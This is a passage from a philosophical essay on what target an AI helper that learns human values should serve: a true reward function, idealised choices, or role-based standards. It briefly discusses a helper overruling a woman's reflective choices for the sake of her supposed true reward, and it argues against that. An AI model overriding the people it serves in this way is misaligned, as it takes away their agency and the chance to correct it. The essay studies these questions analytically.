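The wanting signal comes close to meeting the conditions for representing value. It varies with how hard the animal will work, it contributes to behaviour, and experimenters can increase behaviour by increasing the signal. A helper that identified $\theta$ with this signal would bring an addict more of the drug, even if he had asked for help giving it up.

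We could tell the helper to use liking instead, but people also pursue things they don't expect to enjoy, such as finishing a marathon or telling a friend the truth. Or we could say that $\theta$ is what the addict really wants, as shown by his plans and regrets, but then we would have to decide which of his states counts, as with the coffee drinker's craving and her intention to stop. So even if realism about reward is true, there may be several real quantities that a machine could use as its target.

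### Inferring mental states and predicting behaviour

The strongest case for considering people's psychology comes from the failures of machines that only predict their behaviour. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that algorithms that learn people's preferences from their behaviour fail to reflect those preferences when psychological biases affect their decisions. They don't think better technology alone will solve this.

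Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that watches what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. If she finishes every bag of crisps in the house, a pantry that predicts her eating accurately will buy more, though she might prefer to have none. They give two similar examples: a recommender system predicts clicks when its designers hope to identify preferences, and an algorithm that replaces a radiologist predicts hurried diagnoses when its designers hope for reflective judgements. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the real goal in such cases requires understanding a mental state that must be "inverted from the behavior".

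This is a convincing case against predicting ordinary behaviour and acting on it, but it less clearly favours an inner quantity over idealised choices. We can naturally understand a radiologist's reflective judgement as the diagnosis she would give if she were rested and had enough time. We can find out what that is by showing her the same scan on another day. Likewise, we can ask the pantry's owner on a Sunday morning what she would like to have in the house next week.

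But mental states may be the best guide to those choices when we can't ask. Two people might click on the same video, one out of interest and one out of boredom. If we know which is which, we can predict who would choose it again after thinking about it. A machine could therefore infer mental states to predict idealised choices, without treating any of them as the person's true reward.

Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a human would only let a machine imitate her. To do better, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, which he calls "the main affair". Idealisation is another way to specify how the machine should depart from her actual behaviour, but someone still has to specify the better conditions, just as someone would otherwise have to supply a theory of mistakes. Christiano also suspects that progress in cognitive science won't answer the question of what a human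 wants, and may instead show that it wasn't well defined.

### Comparing the two targets

| | A reward that the human knows | An idealised choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | Requires a stable value for every outcome, which people may lack | Requires only dispositions to choose, which even a look-up agent has |
| **Uniqueness** | Wanting, liking and planning may supply rival candidates | Depends on the idealisation, the order of experiences and the rule for combining answers |
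| **Mistakes** | Any action that earns less reward than another available action | Any choice the person would reverse after the idealisation |
| **Unfamiliar situations** | Works if the reward depends on features that the new situation shares with the old | Requires a prediction about a person in conditions that nobody may have observed |

Idealised choices have a stronger claim to exist than a true reward function does, but so little is needed for them to exist that even the machine that picks its moves from random digits has them. It is disposed to keep picking at random after receiving more information, yet nobody would conclude that it has interests for a helper to serve. We therefore learn very little from the existence of idealised choices, as from the existence of some reward function that fits the behaviour, until we have a reason to care about those choices.

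The two targets differ most clearly on mistakes that survive reflection. Suppose a woman would go on working 80 hours a week however much she learned and however long she thought about it, although a reliable measure of liking showed that she enjoyed her free time far more. She is making a mistake every week if her true reward is what she likes, but not if the standard is her idealised choice. Someone who thinks people can be permanently wrong about their own good will prefer the first standard. The second is safer for a machine to act on, because a helper that followed the first would have to overrule her with no prospect that she would ever agree. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues have a similar concern when they recommend designing algorithms that improve people's decisions while preserving their agency.

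In unfamiliar situations, a known reward would be more useful than an idealised choice. If a woman's reward depended only on quiet, company and cost, a machine could work out how much she would value life in a kind of town that nobody has built yet. To use her idealised choice, it would have to simulate her learning about the town, and small errors in the simulation might lead her to a different choice. But the advantage of a known reward depends on the assumption that her reward has that form. Christiano thinks simple models of goals and errors work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or setting good policies.

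Yudkowsky handles unfamiliar situations by treating advice to refrain differently from advice to act. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. When an extrapolation becomes too uncertain, he wants the machine to stop or consult its programmers instead of guessing. An assistance game can also reward a robot for being cautious when it is unsure about $\theta$. But $\theta$ has a value by definition in that game, whereas Yudkowsky's machine may be waiting for an answer that humanity hasn't yet settled.

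Both targets assume that a machine should serve preferences of some kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences don't capture the full content of human values. A preference for visiting one's mother over going to the cinema, for example, doesn't show whether the reason is love, duty or guilt. They also argue that a single utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be compared on one scale. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

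Ordinary professional life offers some support for this. A good pharmacist doesn't need to estimate a customer's utility function to refuse to sell a dangerous combination of drugs. Such role-based standards also give guidance when a customer's wishes are confused or conflict with other people's. They reduce the need to learn preferences but don't remove it, because the pharmacist still has to find out what the customer is trying to treat and which side effects she would rather avoid. The standards also depend on agreement, and people can agree because they are misinformed, tired or afraid. To say which agreements should bind a machine, we would again have to specify the conditions under which people's choices carry authority.
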